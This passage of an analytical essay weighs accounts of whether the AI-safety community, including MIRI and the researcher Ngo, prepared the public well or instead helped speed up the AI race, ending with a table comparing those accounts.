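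About 31 months passed between Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and the publication of the book. If somebody had started the same work when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and taken as long, the book would have come out in December 2022, just after ChatGPT. Although it would have had less evidence to draw on and might have sold badly because the public was not yet familiar with conversational AI, it would have been available when reporters started calling.

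### Was the community readier than it looked?

The commenter who rejected Ras1513's premise in July 2023 would dispute much of this. A few years earlier, hardly any serious newspaper or government would have discussed extinction by AI. The commenter attributed the favourable press and government money that followed ChatGPT to two decades of patient work.

This argument has some merit. ChatGPT's release may explain why people suddenly worried about AI, but it doesn't explain why extinction was among their worries. Without the field's earlier work, the public might have talked only about cheating, propaganda and lost jobs. People had to have worked out why a very capable machine might be hard to control, and to know which scientists and executives would sign a statement about it.

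A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the field deserves much credit. The commenter asks whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has many ideas that *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Dune* had not already covered, and can't name a particular alignment breakthrough from MIRI's 25 years. The films gave people the idea of machines turning on their makers, but they gave senators no reason to think it might really happen and did not persuade the head of any AI company to sign anything.

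The groundwork may explain why the idea became respectable, but something could still have been missing. The commenter compared 2023 with a world in which nobody had done any groundwork, while Ras1513 compared it with one in which people had done the same groundwork and also trained some spokespeople. Both could be right, and MIRI's shortage of people to interview suggests that Ras1513's world would have been at least somewhat better.

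### The wrong allies

Ngo gives the harshest verdict, in a sequence of essays published in 2026. He worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* describes him as now independent. The community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he thinks it mostly did the opposite. In *What just happened?* he calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the reverse of one's stated goals.

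He claims that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. He does not claim to know that speeding AI up was bad for the world, because he doubts he can predict effects on that scale.

His explanation starts with the habit of judging each decision by its likely effect on the future. A clever person can nearly always imagine a scenario in which the prestigious or well-paid choice is the helpful one. Colleagues could have challenged such reasoning, but they were too charitable to powerful people, or too afraid of them.

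The arguments about overhangs are Ngo's best example. People justified speeding up one ingredient of AI by saying that this would use up the easy gains, and that a shortage of another ingredient would slow progress later. But other people who worried about safety were working to speed up the other ingredients too. Ngo remembers Altman telling him, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang in computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make computing power more plentiful.

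According to Ngo, DeepMind's leaders paid fairly little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and warned them that they were falling behind. Irving helped to start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020. People who worried about AI were therefore pushing the race forward at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and they did not need press coverage to do so.

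Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He admits that he joined OpenAI largely for prestige and closeness to power, and in a forum comment he told an earlier critic, "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was". These admissions make him more believable about his own motives than about other people's, which he mostly has to infer. He also has a cause to promote, since he wants the field to turn towards slower, more fundamental science.

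He thinks Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which had no prestige, was much better at attracting people who could think clearly about alignment than the pursuit of prestige was. MIRI's records from 2013 support him on recruits, but not on large donors. He is also more enthusiastic about campaigners for a pause than about the rest of the community, because they have shown courage. But he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics, and worries that some of their strategies could help concentrate power in very few hands.

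His opinion of government, or at least his emphasis, has changed. In 2023 he wanted someone with solid Washington credentials to say publicly that they feared an AI takeover. By 2026 he doubted even the effort to make Washington take AGI more seriously. One reader saw a tension in his essays, which seem to fault the community both for alerting outsiders and for seeking power without them.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls attending a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon, but they asked the audience to keep this quiet because outsiders might conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, some influential people had an urgent reason to prepare the public but withheld it for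 fear of speeding up AI.

### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai objected that Ngo was too kind to the early community, whose intellectual clarity Ngo had praised. Dai pointed to MIRI's old plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and thought that people in general, MIRI included, are bad at strategy. On this view, bad incentives and prestigious allies only made an older problem worse. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed harmlessly, because MIRI never got past the first step, which was to solve the theory. That is a fair point about the result, but a group with such a plan would have had little reason to engage the public even if no company or funder had tempted it.

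Another reader proposed a simpler explanation, that improving AI was much easier than aligning it and that telling people AGI matters will inevitably lead some of them to race towards it. If so, the poor result may not show that anybody made a mistake, since every available strategy might have ended much the same way. This is the hardest objection for Ngo to answer, because he would need to describe a strategy that would have done better. One of his supporters offered a simple rule that would at least have favoured warning the public: tell people true and important things, don't hide your views, and don't found companies that speed AI up.

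A longer reply on LessWrong argued that Ngo overestimates how much power the community had. The existing commitments of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not match. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, for example, while DeepMind's rules allowed it to consider how dangerous its rivals' models already were. Even if the community had persuaded all three to promise to stop together at some level of danger, other companies were close behind. By one index of capabilities, Meta's best model was one point behind one of Anthropic's in July 2024, and a year later Elon Musk's xAI had caught up with one of OpenAI's best models.

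The reply concludes that alerting the American government was probably not a mistake, since hardly anything else could restrain a company like xAI. It also notes that winning a fight inside OpenAI would have needed outside pressure, which may have been scarce. This is a good defence of individual researchers who could not change their employers' plans, but a poor one of neglecting the public, because an earlier campaign might have supplied that pressure.

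### What each account is judging

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look, because the writers are judging different people by different standards.

| Account | Who counts as the community | Outreach it has in mind | What it counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of McLean's experts | People who put technical work first | The public and policymakers | Public support and good policy |
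| MIRI in 2024 | Mainly its own staff | Officials, their advisers and the public | An international halt |
| The July 2023 commenter | Everyone who did the groundwork | Twenty years of explaining the risk | Newspapers and governments taking it seriously |
| Ngo in 2026 | Alignment researchers and their funders | Winning over companies, academics and governments | Alignment advancing faster than capabilities |
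| The longer reply to Ngo | Safety-minded people in and around the companies | Pressure on companies and governments | Companies slowing down together |
| Transformer | A small circle, mostly around San Francisco | A coalition with people worried about jobs, children and data centres | Enough political power to regulate AI |

The extinction statement is consistent with nearly every account in the table. The heads of three leading companies signed it, which the July 2023 commenter could cite as proof that the groundwork had succeeded and Ngo could cite as proof that the community had helped create the race. MIRI took the statement as a sign that the world had become more willing to listen. They do not disagree about what happened, so the statement cannot settle which of them is right.

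The accounts disagree about what to tell the American government. MIRI wants officials to understand the whole danger because it thinks they won't pass strong enough laws otherwise. The government is one of the few things that could stop a reckless company, according to the longer reply to Ngo. Ngo fears that officials who learn how powerful AI is will decide to build it faster.
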